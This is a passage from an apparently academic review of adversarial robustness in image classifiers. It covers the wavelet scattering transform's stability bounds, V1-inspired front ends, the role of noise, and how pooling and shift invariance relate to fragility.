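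### From fragile neurons to fragile perception

Guo and colleagues asked how perception can be so robust when the neurons behind it are so sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that this is a paradox only if a few IT neurons signal each category. If the monkey still saw a dog while a "pressure gauge" neuron fired at its highest rate, then the category must depend on the activity of many neurons. They assume the monkey did still see a dog, but its behavior can't confirm this because it only had to keep its gaze steady.

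Their more general point is that a system can be more or less robust than its individual neurons. Suppose a readout averages 100 neurons that all respond more to dogs than to gauges by the same amount. If the worst directions for these neurons are at right angles to one another, an attack designed for one neuron moves the average only a hundredth as far as it moves that neuron. The best attack on the average moves it a tenth as far as the best attack on a single neuron moves that neuron. Averaging leaves the difference between dogs and gauges unchanged, so the readout is ten times as robust as a single neuron. If all the neurons share one worst direction, averaging gives no protection. Conversely, a readout that greatly magnifies a slight difference between two robust neurons can be fragile. The system's robustness therefore depends on how the sensitivities of different neurons line up, which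 can't be measured by attacking one site at a time.

Experiments with people test the whole visual system. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of perturbed images, one of which had been altered to make artificial networks more likely to label it, for example, a cat. When asked which image looked more like a cat, people chose that one more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on the 0–255 scale. But a forced choice can reveal a bias much too weak to change what someone would call the object.

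In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people images altered by perturbations with a Euclidean size of up to 30. Perturbations computed against adversarially trained networks often changed the category that people reported, and could even steer them toward a chosen one, while those computed against ordinary networks had little effect. Some of the apparent robustness of human vision may therefore have come from testing it with weak attacks, much as a weak attack makes a network look robust.

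The second column of the table compares these sizes for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input for ResNet-50. It shows how many brightness steps each value in the image would change by if the perturbation were spread evenly.

| Euclidean size | Steps per value | Effect or use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Measurable change in the firing of IT sites |
| 3 | 2 | Limit used to train the robust networks that Guo and colleagues tested; also the size of a 2-step change to every value |
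| 4 | 2.6 | Images of the least effective category drive an IT site like its favorite category |
| 10 | 6.6 | Response of IT sites exceeds that to any favorite category |
| 12.2 | 8 | The common limit of 8/255, if every value changes fully |
| 30 | 20 | People often report a different category |

Ordinary classifiers of such images typically fail at a perturbation size of about 1 or less. Deliberately chosen perturbations can also change people's answers, but the ones known to do so are about thirty times larger. The gap could shrink, because attacks on people have to rely on a substitute network, and a more accurate substitute might yield smaller perturbations that work.

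## What the scattering transform guarantees

The wavelet scattering transform is a convolutional network with fixed filters, and a single number, J, sets the width of its pooling window. Researchers can therefore widen the pooling without retraining the network. They can't widen the pooling in a monkey's visual cortex, and training a network with wider pooling usually changes its filters as well. In *Group Invariant Scattering*, Mallat (2011) chose the filters so that he could prove how the features respond when an image shifts, warps or changes in any other way.

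### Why wavelets

The Fourier transform is a simpler way to get shift invariance. It breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies and gives each wave's strength, or modulus, and its phase, which fixes where the crests lie. Shifting the signal moves the crests but leaves every modulus unchanged, so the moduli are perfectly invariant to shifts.

However, Fourier moduli are unstable to slight stretching. A 1% stretch lowers every frequency by about 1%. Suppose a signal is a burst of waves whose frequencies span a band 1 unit wide. The stretch moves a band around 10 by 0.1, so it still mostly overlaps its old position. It moves a band around 1,000 by 10, so the Fourier moduli of the burst and its stretched copy barely overlap. Mallat shows that, for a very small stretch, the change in the moduli is proportional to the amount of stretching times the frequency. Since the frequency can be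 arbitrarily high, no fixed multiple of the amount of stretching bounds the change for every signal.

A wavelet is a short burst of waves that averages to zero, and Mallat makes a family from one wavelet by shrinking, enlarging and rotating it. Smaller wavelets pick up higher frequencies and cover proportionally wider bands. If each band is half as wide as its center frequency, a 1% stretch shifts a wave's frequency by 2% of the band's width, whether the center is 10 or 1,000. This stability comes with some loss of selectivity, because one high-frequency wavelet combines many waves that the Fourier transform keeps separate.

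### From wavelets to features

A wavelet's responses are equivariant to shifts but not invariant. Averaging them doesn't help, because the crests and troughs cancel to zero. Mallat therefore takes the modulus first. Each response is a complex number whose modulus measures the strength of the local wave and whose phase gives the position of its crests. Dropping the phase leaves a smoother, nonnegative map that no longer averages to zero.

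Mallat chose the modulus because he wanted an operation that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after a warp, never increases the distance between two signals, and preserves the size of each response. Only operations that treat each position separately meet the first two conditions. Among those that also preserve size, the modulus gives the smoothest results.

Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, compute the features of a digital image in three steps:

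1. They average the image over windows about 2^J pixels wide and keep one value per window. These zeroth-order features are a small, blurred copy of the image.
2. They filter the original image with wavelets of J sizes and L orientations, take the modulus and average over the same windows. This gives the first-order features, with one map for each size and orientation.
3. They go back to the moduli from step 2 as they were before averaging, filter them with larger wavelets, take the modulus again and average. These second-order features recover some of the detail that the averaging in step 2 removed.

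The first-order features are |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ and the second-order features are ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ, where x is the image, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets, φ is the averaging window and ∗ is convolution. Step 3 needs only larger wavelets because taking the modulus moves a signal's energy to lower frequencies. Oyallon and colleagues stop at the second order because third-order features would contain very little energy.

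A signal made of two waves shows what the second round adds. Suppose one wave has frequency 100 and height 1, the other has frequency 110 and height 0.5, and a wavelet responds to each with a modulus equal to its height. The waves reinforce each other in some places and partly cancel in others, so the modulus of their sum swings between 1.5 and 0.5, ten times per unit of length. Its average over a wide window is about 1.06. A single wave of height 1.06 has a constant modulus with the same average, so this first-order feature is the same for both signals. But a second wavelet tuned to frequency 10 responds to the swings and gives zero for the single wave.

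### Bounds on distances, shifts and warps

Write ‖f‖ for the Euclidean length of an image f, and S_J f for the list of all its scattering features when the window is 2^J wide. Mallat proves that for any two images f and h,

‖S_J f − S_J h‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖.

The scattering features of two images are never farther apart than the images are, so the transform has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Mallat ensures this by scaling the wavelets and the averaging window so that their squared responses add up to 1 at every frequency. Filtering then preserves the distance between two images. Taking the modulus can't increase that distance, because |a| and |b| never differ by more than a and b do, so repeating the two operations can't increase it either.

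This inequality covers adversarial perturbations. If h = f + δ, the features change by at most ‖δ‖, whether δ comes from camera noise or from an attacker who knows every filter. Attacks of Euclidean size 1 typically make ordinary classifiers fail, but they can move the scattering features by at most 1.

Whether a change of 1 matters depends on how far apart the classes are in feature space. Suppose images from different classes always have features at least ε apart, and a readout assigns each image to the class with the nearest features. Any perturbation shorter than ε/2 leaves the image's features closer to its own class than to any other, so the robust radius is at least ε/2. This ideal readout uses the features of every possible image. A trained readout can be much steeper in some directions, which makes attacks on scattering classifiers possible.

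For wavelets that meet a technical condition, the transform also preserves length, so ‖S_J f‖ = ‖f‖. This does not guarantee that different signals have different features. For example, if f averages to zero over every window, then f and −f are 2‖f‖ apart but have identical features, because the modulus removes the sign.

Mallat showed that, for any fixed shift, the distance between the features of an image and those of its shifted copy goes to zero as J grows, though the invariance is only approximate at any finite J. For reasonably regular images, his bound on this distance is proportional to the size of the shift divided by 2^J, apart from a factor that grows slowly with J. Doubling the window therefore roughly halves the bound.

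A warp moves each point x of the image by its own displacement τ(x). Write ‖τ‖ for the largest displacement and ‖∇τ‖ for the fastest rate at which the displacement changes from point to point. A plain shift has a ‖∇τ‖ of 0, and a 1% stretch has a ‖∇τ‖ of 0.01. Finally, ‖Hτ‖ is the largest second derivative of the displacement, which is high if the stretching itself changes abruptly. If f′ is the warped image and ‖∇τ‖ is at most 1/2, then

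‖S_J f′ − S_J f‖ ≤ C m ‖f‖ (‖τ‖/2^J + max(J, 1)‖∇τ‖ + ‖Hτ‖).

Here m is the number of orders (3 for the features above), and the constant C depends on the wavelets but not on the image or the warp. The term ‖τ‖/2^J is the effect of moving the image, and a wide window makes it small. For images of a fixed extent and a wide enough window, Mallat removes this term and the factor max(J, 1), so only the derivatives of the warp remain.

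Consider an image 256 pixels wide with alternating dark and light vertical stripes, each 2 pixels wide. A 1% horizontal stretch with the left edge fixed moves the right edge by 2.56 pixels, so dark stripes near that edge land roughly where light ones were. Many pixels change completely, yet ‖∇τ‖ is only 0.01 and ‖Hτ‖ is 0.

The features still change under a warp. For a uniform stretch, Mallat proves that the change is at least about half the amount of stretching times ‖f‖. Complete invariance to warps would be harmful because a series of small warps can change the content of an image, as Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues illustrate in *Bayesian Scattering* (2026).

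Mallat also proved a version of the warping bound for an infinitely deep transform. It replaces m‖f‖ with a sum, over all layers, of the norm of the signal that reaches each layer. Führ and Getter (2024), in *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow*, show that this sum is infinite for some signals, so the bound gives no limit for them, and that such signals exist arbitrarily close to any signal. But their construction requires energy at ever higher frequencies, which a digital image cannot contain because its resolution is limited. The version for a fixed number of orders also holds for every signal, so the problem hardly matters here.

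An adversarial perturbation need not resemble a smooth warp. When it doesn't, the warping bound offers no additional protection, and the protection comes from the inequality that prevents the scattering transform from increasing the distance between any two inputs.

### Pooling width as a dial

Another inequality of Mallat's shows what happens when only the pooling changes:

‖S_{J+1} f − S_{J+1} h‖ ≤ ‖S_J f − S_J h‖.

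Widening the window never moves the features of two images farther apart. This is useful for an image and its shifted copy, but it also applies to images a classifier must distinguish, such as a Samoyed and a white wolf. Mallat's 2016 paper describes this trade-off between separation and contraction. Raising J increases contraction and reduces separation.

The guaranteed radius of ε/2 therefore cannot increase as J rises. This supports the explanation that pooling makes networks fragile by bringing the classes closer together. However, the actual radius may exceed the guarantee, because wider pooling can shrink the effect of a perturbation as much as it shrinks the distance between the classes.

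Because the transform never increases the distance between two images, no features could do better by this measure than an ideal readout of the raw pixels. But that readout would need examples of every object in every position. A real readout can learn from fewer examples when the transform contracts distances, though its margin may be smaller.

How much closer the modulus brings two images depends partly on their wavelet responses. Responses of 3 and −3 are 6 apart before the modulus and equal after it, while responses of 3 and 0 stay 3 apart. Mallat prefers wavelets that respond at few places in an image because the modulus then brings fewer pairs of images closer together.

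The best window size also depends on the task. In a texture such as sand, each window contains a different sample of the same random pattern, so averaging over the whole image mostly removes chance variation. But in a photograph of a motorcycle, the same averaging discards the arrangement of the parts. Mallat recommends scattering features for tasks where images in the same class differ mainly by shifts, small deformations or the randomness of a texture.

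### What survives the averaging

Oyallon and colleagues tested how much of a natural image its scattering features preserve by trying to rebuild the image from them. They started with faint random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent for about 200 steps to bring its features as close as possible to the original's. Then they compared the two images pixel by pixel and by their features.

The table shows the results next to the number of features for a grayscale image of 256 by 256 pixels (65,536 in total). The counts follow from the three steps above with eight wavelet orientations (L = 8), as in Oyallon and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The steps produce 1 + JL + J(J − 1)L²/2 maps, each with one value per window.

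| J | Window width (pixels) | Features | Features per pixel | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 331,776 | 5.1 | Good |
| 3 | 8 | 222,208 | 3.4 | Good |
| 4 | 16 | 106,752 | 1.6 | Good |
| 5 | 32 | 43,584 | 0.67 | Visibly degraded |
| 6 | 64 | 16,144 | 0.25 | Visibly degraded |
| 7 | 128 | 5,604 | 0.09 | Only some textures |

The reconstructions deteriorated once there were fewer features than pixels. At J = 5 and 6, parts of the rebuilt image were blurred or in the wrong place, even though its features almost matched those of the original. So the search had succeeded, and very different images can have nearly the same features at these scales. The evidence is less clear at J = 7, where the features matched less closely. Gradient descent may have missed a better solution, and the large wavelets also left artifacts.

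How well an image can be reconstructed depends on the image as well as the number of features. In his 2016 paper, Mallat averaged features over the whole of an image with very sparse wavelet responses and reconstructed it almost perfectly from them, except for its position. The same method failed on the motorcycle image.

A classifier needs much less information than a reconstruction does. With J = 4, Oyallon and colleagues trained a readout that classified 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, about the same as AlexNet's 56.9% (AlexNet is a convolutional network from 2012). With a smaller window and a ten-layer network on top, they reached 68.7%, compared with 68.9% for a fully trained 18-layer network. Moderate pooling over fixed filters therefore leaves the classes distinct enough for good clean accuracy. But these figures don't measure the distance between the classes, which determines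 the guaranteed radius.

### Distinct orbits can still be close

Invariance does not by itself require the losses in the table. To prove that invariant features can still distinguish all orbits, Anselmi and colleagues first imagine applying a random transformation from a group, such as a random shift, to an image. The result has a probability distribution over the image's orbit, and two images have the same distribution only if they lie on the same orbit.

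Such a distribution has as many dimensions as the image has pixels, so Anselmi and colleagues reduce it to distributions of single numbers. They multiply each transformed image by a template, pixel by pixel, and add up the products. The distributions of these sums for all possible templates determine the original distribution, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold. The share of sums at or below each threshold fully describes the distribution for one template.

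For shifts, this means sliding a template across the image, applying a threshold to each response and averaging over all positions, which is a convolutional layer followed by average pooling. The threshold helps with the row of seven pixels in the opening section, where neither the average nor the maximum alone separated all three patterns. The share of the six responses that reach 2 does separate them, since it is 1/6 for one bar, 2/6 for two bars and 0 for the dots.

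The theorem assumes a compact group in which the order of transformations doesn't matter. Shifts that wrap around the edges of a digital image qualify, but combinations of shifts and rotations don't, because their order changes the result. The theorem also requires every possible template and threshold. With a finite number of templates, the features are only "almost" selective. For a given set of images, the number of templates needed to estimate the distances between their orbits grows with the logarithm of the number of images, and halving the permitted error takes four times as many templates.

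The conflict between selectivity and invariance thus comes partly from limited resources. It also involves stability, because a representation can tell orbits apart without keeping them far apart, or at distances that reflect how different the images are. Anselmi and colleagues compare two images by finding the largest difference between their shares at any threshold for each template, then averaging these differences over templates to get a value between 0 and 1.

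When two uniform gray images differ very slightly in brightness, almost every template gives one response at all positions in the first image and a slightly different response at all positions in the second. A threshold between these two responses separates the images completely, so a perturbation in brightness, however small, can put their features at a distance of 1, the largest possible.

Anselmi and colleagues suggest replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one in practice, which would limit this effect. But a very gradual threshold would also bring the features of different orbits closer together. Anselmi and colleagues left open how to preserve distances, and later work on max filters took up that question. Scattering has the reverse limitation, since Mallat's inequalities bound how far features can move but set no minimum distance between the features of different orbits.

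### From fixed filters to learned ones

Fixed filters reduce accuracy when the differences within a class go beyond shifts and warps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Oyallon and colleagues reached 84.7% accuracy with fully connected layers on scattering features, while a fully trained network reached 96.0%. In 2016, Mallat suggested that learned filters can do better by sending similar-looking images from different classes to separate channels. Later layers would then contract the variation within each channel without bringing the classes together. He presented this as a framework and did not prove that training finds such filters.

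Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, extend the guarantees to many learned networks by separating a fixed part from a learned one. In the fixed part, each layer maps every patch of its input to a point in a much larger space, without stretching distances, and then pools by Gaussian averaging. A network with suitable smooth nonlinearities is equivalent to a linear readout of the resulting features. If Φ(x) denotes the features of an image x, f(x) the network's output and ‖f‖ the size of the readout, then

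|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

Training affects this bound only through ‖f‖. For networks with other nonlinearities, including the rectifier, Bietti and Mairal replace ‖f‖ with the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance. Ten layers with a norm of 2 have a product of 1,024, so the bound can be very weak. The network may stretch distances by far less than this product, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most.

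In Bietti and Mairal's analysis of warps, the constant in the bound for images grows with the cube of the patch size relative to the pooling scale of the layer below. They therefore recommend small filters, such as 3 by 3, in many layers, with moderate pooling between them. To be invariant to a group, a network needs to pool over the group only at the end, while pooling in earlier layers mainly helps with stability to warps.

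They also prove that their fixed features lose no information if each layer's stride is no larger than its patches. But recovering the image means undoing the averaging, which can be unstable. Gaussian averaging with a standard deviation σ reduces the amplitude of a wave with wavelength 1.57σ by a factor of about 3,000, so a readout needs weights about 3,000 times larger to restore it.

A readout that exactly reversed the averaging would be harmless, because it would only restore a perturbation of the same wavelength to its original size. But a trained readout only approximates this reversal, and if its large weights point in slightly the wrong direction, they can magnify changes unrelated to the class.

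The width of the filters' frequency bands also matters, at least for warps. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* (2026) analyzes filters with narrower bands than wavelets, which separate orientations and frequencies more finely. Suppose the band at frequency 2^j is about 2^(βj) wide, where β is 1 for wavelets and smaller for narrower filters. With β = 1/2, the band near frequency 1,024 is 32 wide, and a 1% shear can shift a wave's frequency sideways by about 10, less than the band's width. Near frequency 1,048,576, the band is 1,024 wide, but the same shear can shift the frequency by about 10,000, past several neighboring bands.

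If the frequency is high enough, an arbitrarily small warp can therefore move energy between channels and change the features a great deal. Images whose fine detail is faint enough avoid this problem. The paper proves that the exact requirement is 1 − β derivatives, in an average sense that allows fractional derivatives. Greater selectivity does reduce stability here, but only to warps. The inequality that limits all distances holds for narrow and wide filters alike, provided their squared responses add up to 1 at every frequency, so narrow bands alone don't weaken the bound on adversarial perturbations.

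Another approach is to initialize a network as a scattering transform and limit how far training can move its weights. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network trained on real textures. It treats a texture as a sample from a random process and uses scattering features to estimate that process's statistics. The network computes these features exactly before training, and its weights can move only a limited distance, so the trained network still computes roughly the same statistics.

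Such a limit should also preserve part of Mallat's guarantee. If a layer's matrix starts with a spectral norm of at most 1 and training moves it by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1, its spectral norm can't exceed 1.1. Three such layers can stretch a distance by a factor of at most 1.1³, or about 1.33. Ordinary training has no such limit, so the norms can grow as long as this reduces the loss.

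## Attacks on classifiers built on fixed wavelet and V1-like filters

Mallat's inequality limits how far a perturbation can move the scattering features, but not how much the readout's output changes in response. If the filters and pooling are fixed, training can change only the readout, so attacks on such classifiers show how much of the fragility comes from the readout.

Oyallon and colleagues trained a linear classifier on scattering features of ImageNet photographs, with windows 16 pixels wide. To attack it, they picked a wrong class and looked for the smallest step along the signs of the gradient that made the classifier choose it. In their example, the classifier labeled an altered photograph of a cat "magnetic compass", and the change was faint enough that they magnified it for display. They concluded that features with a Lipschitz constant of 1 aren't enough for robustness when only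 a linear classifier follows, and suggested that a nonlinear classifier designed to withstand noise might do better.

The attack's success rate can't be estimated from one image. The classifier's clean accuracy was also only 17.4%, so many of the images it classified correctly were probably close to a decision boundary. But a single example is enough to disprove the claim that any classifier built on features that never increase the distance between inputs is robust.

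### How a readout can undo the guarantee

Suppose an image is the sum of two patterns, fine stripes with strength a and uniform brightness with strength b. The patterns are orthogonal, and each has a Euclidean length of 1. In the first class a is 1, and in the second it is −1, which swaps the light and dark stripes. Brightness does not depend on the class and varies only between −0.05 and 0.05. The classes are 2 apart, so the best possible robust radius is 1.

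If we now blur the image with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is about half a stripe cycle, the amplitude of the stripes falls by a factor of 100 and the brightness stays the same, so the features become 0.01a and b. The blur never increases the distance between two images, but it leaves the classes only 0.02 apart, so a linear readout needs a weight of 100 on the first feature to restore the original score gap.

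Weights of 100 and 0 would undo the blur exactly. But if the brighter training images happen to belong mostly to the first class, training may also put a small weight on brightness, such as 5. Weights of 100 and 5 point less than 3 degrees from the ideal direction.

| Features | Readout weights | Score | Lipschitz constant of the whole | Robust radius at a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 and 0.05 | a + 0.05b | 1.00 | 1.00 |
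| Blurred | 100 and 0 | a | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blurred | 100 and 5 | a + 5b | 5.1 | 0.20 |

The first and last readouts are wrong by the same angle. This error hardly matters without the blur, but with the blur the robust radius falls by a factor of five. Both readouts classify every clean image correctly, because 5b never exceeds 0.25. An attacker can fool the last readout mainly by darkening the image slightly, while barely changing the stripes.

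The readout alone has a Lipschitz constant of about 100, but the whole classifier's is only 5.1, because the blur shrinks the direction that the readout magnifies most. The damage comes from magnifying brightness, which the blur does not shrink. This is the uneven stretching that explanation (b) in the opening section requires.

Ordinary preprocessing can also magnify features unevenly. In a different experiment, Oyallon and colleagues standardized the scattering features before the learned layers, which involves dividing each one by its standard deviation over the dataset. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 is multiplied by 100, and Mallat's bound no longer applies to the result.

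### VOneNet

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) built VOneNet by replacing the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of V1 and training the rest in the usual way. They got the idea after comparing 30 networks and finding that those whose features better predicted recordings from monkey V1 also kept more of their accuracy under weak attacks (r = 0.85).

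The V1 model has three stages:

1. Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade out toward the edges, respond to stripes of a given orientation and width. Dapello and colleagues drew their properties at random from distributions measured in V1.
2. Half of the 512 channels act as simple cells and apply a rectifier. The other half act as complex cells, each combining two Gabor filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, much as the modulus does in a scattering transform.
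3. Each response receives Gaussian noise with a variance equal to the response, because the spike counts of V1 neurons vary by about that much when an animal sees the same image repeatedly. The noise is present in both training and testing.

Random noise makes gradients unreliable because each pass through the network gives a different one, so Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradients from 10 passes at every step of PGD. They used two attack sizes in each of three norms. In the maximum norm, the sizes were 1/1020 and 1/255, or a quarter of a brightness level and one full level.

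The V1 front end raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy under these six attacks from 16.4% to 51.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 52.3% under attack but only 62.4% on clean images. VOneNet thus nearly matched adversarial training against weak attacks, without the extra computation that adversarial training requires.

Dapello and colleagues then removed one component at a time and retrained the network. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points, far more than removing any other component. The networks with and without noise predicted V1 recordings about equally well, so resemblance to V1 in that sense can't explain VOneNet's robustness.

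NeurIPS (2020) published the referees' reports on the paper. One referee was skeptical because dozens of earlier defenses had failed when properly attacked, and objected that 10 passes might be too few to average out such strong noise. After the reply, the referee was still somewhat skeptical but supported publication, partly because others could check the claims with the released code.

### Stronger attacks

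Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, retrained a slightly modified VOneNet and tested it against larger perturbations. They also built a version with a fixed, noisy model of the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (the relay between the eye and V1) in front of the V1 model. The table gives ImageNet accuracy under 64-step PGD.

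| Maximum change per pixel value | ResNet-50 | V1 front end | Retina and V1 front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The large gains at the two smallest perturbation sizes seem to be real. Piper and colleagues averaged over 10 passes too, and raising that to 64 lowered accuracy only marginally, which answers the referee's objection at least for PGD at 1/255. But the protection is almost gone at 4/255, half the size used in the common benchmark.

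Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested both kinds of fixed filters on CIFAR-10 at the full perturbation size of 8/255. In a small network with three convolutional layers, they replaced the first layer with either the V1 model or a scattering transform. In some versions they added Gaussian noise with a constant standard deviation to the scattering features. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD, averaging over 10 passes, and with a version of AutoAttack for randomized models.

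| First layer | Noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | None | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Scattering | 0.10 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering | 0.15 | 50.8% | 24.0% | 41.4% |
| Scattering | 0.35 | 36.0% | 23.0% | 33.5% |
| V1 model | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 model | Neural | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| Random fixed filters | None | 68.7% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters | Neural | 68.3% | 0.07% | 11.3% |
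| Learned, with adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

AutoAttack was stronger than PGD against the adversarially trained network, as expected given that it contains improved versions of PGD, but it was weaker against every network with noise, often by a wide margin. Where PGD left only 24.0% of images correctly classified, AutoAttack left 41.4%, so it missed many perturbations that work. One possible reason is that AutoAttack accepts a perturbation that causes an error in one pass, although the network may classify the same image correctly in the next. The lower of the two figures is therefore the better estimate of robust accuracy, but it is still only an upper limit.

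By this standard, the V1 model scores 9.5%, slightly less than the 10% that a classifier would get on these ten categories, with or without an attack, by giving every image the same label. Scattering with noise does much better than the V1 model but worse than adversarial training. Adversarial training scores 26.2% with a clean accuracy of 58.1%, while scattering with constant noise of 0.10 scores at most 20.7% with a similar clean accuracy (56.3%).

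### Why noise helps

The scattering networks with and without noise use the same wavelets and averaging windows, so their features are equally tolerant of shifts before the noise is added. One scores 0.04% under PGD and another 24.0%, and the invariance they share can't explain that difference.

Noise changes which features are useful to the readout. In the stripe example, suppose each blurred feature receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights of 100 and 5 turn this into noise of about 10 in the score, while the two classes differ by only 2. The readout is then right only about 54% of the time, so keeping such large weights has little benefit in training. The readout will instead rely on features that separate the classes more widely, if there are any. Otherwise it loses accuracy on clean images, as happened with the scattering network, which fell from 76.4% to 50.8%.

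Fixed filters make this more effective, because they can't adapt to the noise. Learned filters could enlarge their responses a hundredfold and make the same noise negligible. With features that never stretch distances, a perturbation of length d moves the features by at most d. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then the probability of any given answer changes by at most

2Φ(d/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This holds for every possible readout. With σ = 0.15 and d = 0.1, the probability changes by at most 26 percentage points. A perturbation of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, and there the bound is practically 100 points and guarantees nothing. The scores at 8/255 are therefore purely experimental. The argument also makes no use of invariance, since it would work equally well for noise added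 to the raw pixels.

With random fixed filters, however, PGD accuracy was only 0.07% even with the neural noise. Su and Kempe concluded that stochasticity alone isn't enough, but the noise also seems to have been weaker relative to the features in this model. It lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points with random filters, compared with 5.8 for the V1 model and 25.6 for scattering with noise of 0.15. The models that lost more clean accuracy also had higher PGD accuracy.

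Their tests of constant noise on the V1 model have a similar problem. The model had almost no robustness with constant noise, but the highest level they tried was 0.35, whereas their formula for neural noise gives even a unit with no response a standard deviation of about 0.76. The constant noise may have failed because it was too weak.

The distribution of noise across features matters too. When Su and Kempe made the noise on scattering features depend on each feature's size, with no noise on features equal to zero, PGD accuracy was only 4.1%, although clean accuracy (58.6%) was close to that with constant noise at 0.10. This is probably because features near zero had so little noise that the readout could still magnify them.

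Dapello and colleagues faced the same question of relative strength when they added neural noise to an ordinary ResNet-50. The noise gave less than half of VOneNet's total improvement, averaged over attacks and common image corruptions. They took this as evidence that noise and V1 features reinforce each other. A referee had suggested that the noise might just be weaker relative to the ResNet's responses. In the published version, they report scaling those responses to match V1's on average. This partly answers the concern, but it doesn't ensure that the differences between classes are equally large compared with the noise.

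Noise can also protect a network by making the attacker's gradients inexact. To separate this effect from better learning, Dapello and colleagues trained VOneNet with noise but switched the noise off during the attack and the test. With exact gradients, more than half of the gain in robustness remained, so most of the benefit against these weak attacks came from what the later layers had learned.

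Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, came closer to isolating the readout, using ordinary learned filters. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing, and froze its first two convolutional layers. They added noise after the second layer and retrained only the later layers on clean images. Under AutoPGD, an improved version of PGD, with a limit of 0.166 (about 42 brightness steps), accuracy was zero without noise, 24% with equal, independent noise on every unit, and 55% with noise concentrated in the directions in which attacks had moved the features.

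That last result fits the account of readout amplification well, because noise in one direction discourages large weights in that direction. But the advantage of directed noise was much smaller against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Some of the 55% may therefore reflect misleading gradients, and a stronger attack could lower that figure.

### The effect of removing pooling

Pooling doesn't seem to be the main source of fragility in these networks, because removing it didn't help. Removing VOneNet's complex cells, which pool over the exact position of stripes, lowered accuracy under attack by 4.5 percentage points. Removing the simple cells, which don't pool, lowered it by 2.0 points. Piper and colleagues removed the whole V1 model from their extended network but kept the noisy retina stage, and accuracy on the six weak attacks fell from 53.8% to 51.8%. Removing the noise from the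 retina stage instead lowered it to 48.5%, even though they increased the noise in V1 to compensate.

These comparisons are evidence against pooling over stripe position as a cause of adversarial fragility, but this pooling is very local, and each change also meant retraining the later layers. Su and Kempe's scattering windows were only 4 pixels wide, and they tried no other width. Their readout recovered some robustness from pooled features but lost a third of its clean accuracy. Repeating the experiment with narrower and wider windows, and with noise scaled to match, would show how much of that loss is due to the pooling.

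## Telling a white dot from a black dot at any position

The networks with fixed filters pooled over small areas, so they are weak evidence about complete shift invariance. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied complete invariance in a task simple enough for exact proofs. The task has two classes with one image each, a white dot on a gray background and a black dot in the same place. They compared a fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for every pixel, with a convolutional network that is exactly invariant to shifts. The shifts wrap around, so a dot shifted off the right edge reappears on the left.

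Singla and colleagues trained both networks on the two images, then searched for the shortest Euclidean perturbation that changed each network's answer. Gray is 0, white is 1, black is −1, and d is the number of pixels. Changing the fully connected network's answer took a perturbation of length close to 1, which produced a plain gray image that could belong to either class. Changing the convolutional network's answer took a perturbation of only about 1/√d, or 0.036 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels (d = 784), and the perturbed image looked just like the original. They concluded that shift invariance can cause adversarial fragility.

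### Why a linear classifier can use only the mean brightness

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold t. A white dot at position i scores wᵢ, and a black dot there scores −wᵢ. An image's distance from the decision boundary is the gap between its score and t, divided by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖. This distance is (wᵢ − t)/‖w‖ for the white dot and (wᵢ + t)/‖w‖ for the black dot, so the smaller of the two is at most wᵢ/‖w‖.

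If the classifier is right at every position, all the weights are positive. Let w₀ be the smallest. Then ‖w‖ is at least √d · w₀, so the robust radius for a dot at that position is at most

w₀ / (√d · w₀) = 1/√d.

The classifier reaches this limit only if all its weights are equal and its threshold is 0. It then checks whether the image is, on average, brighter or darker than gray.

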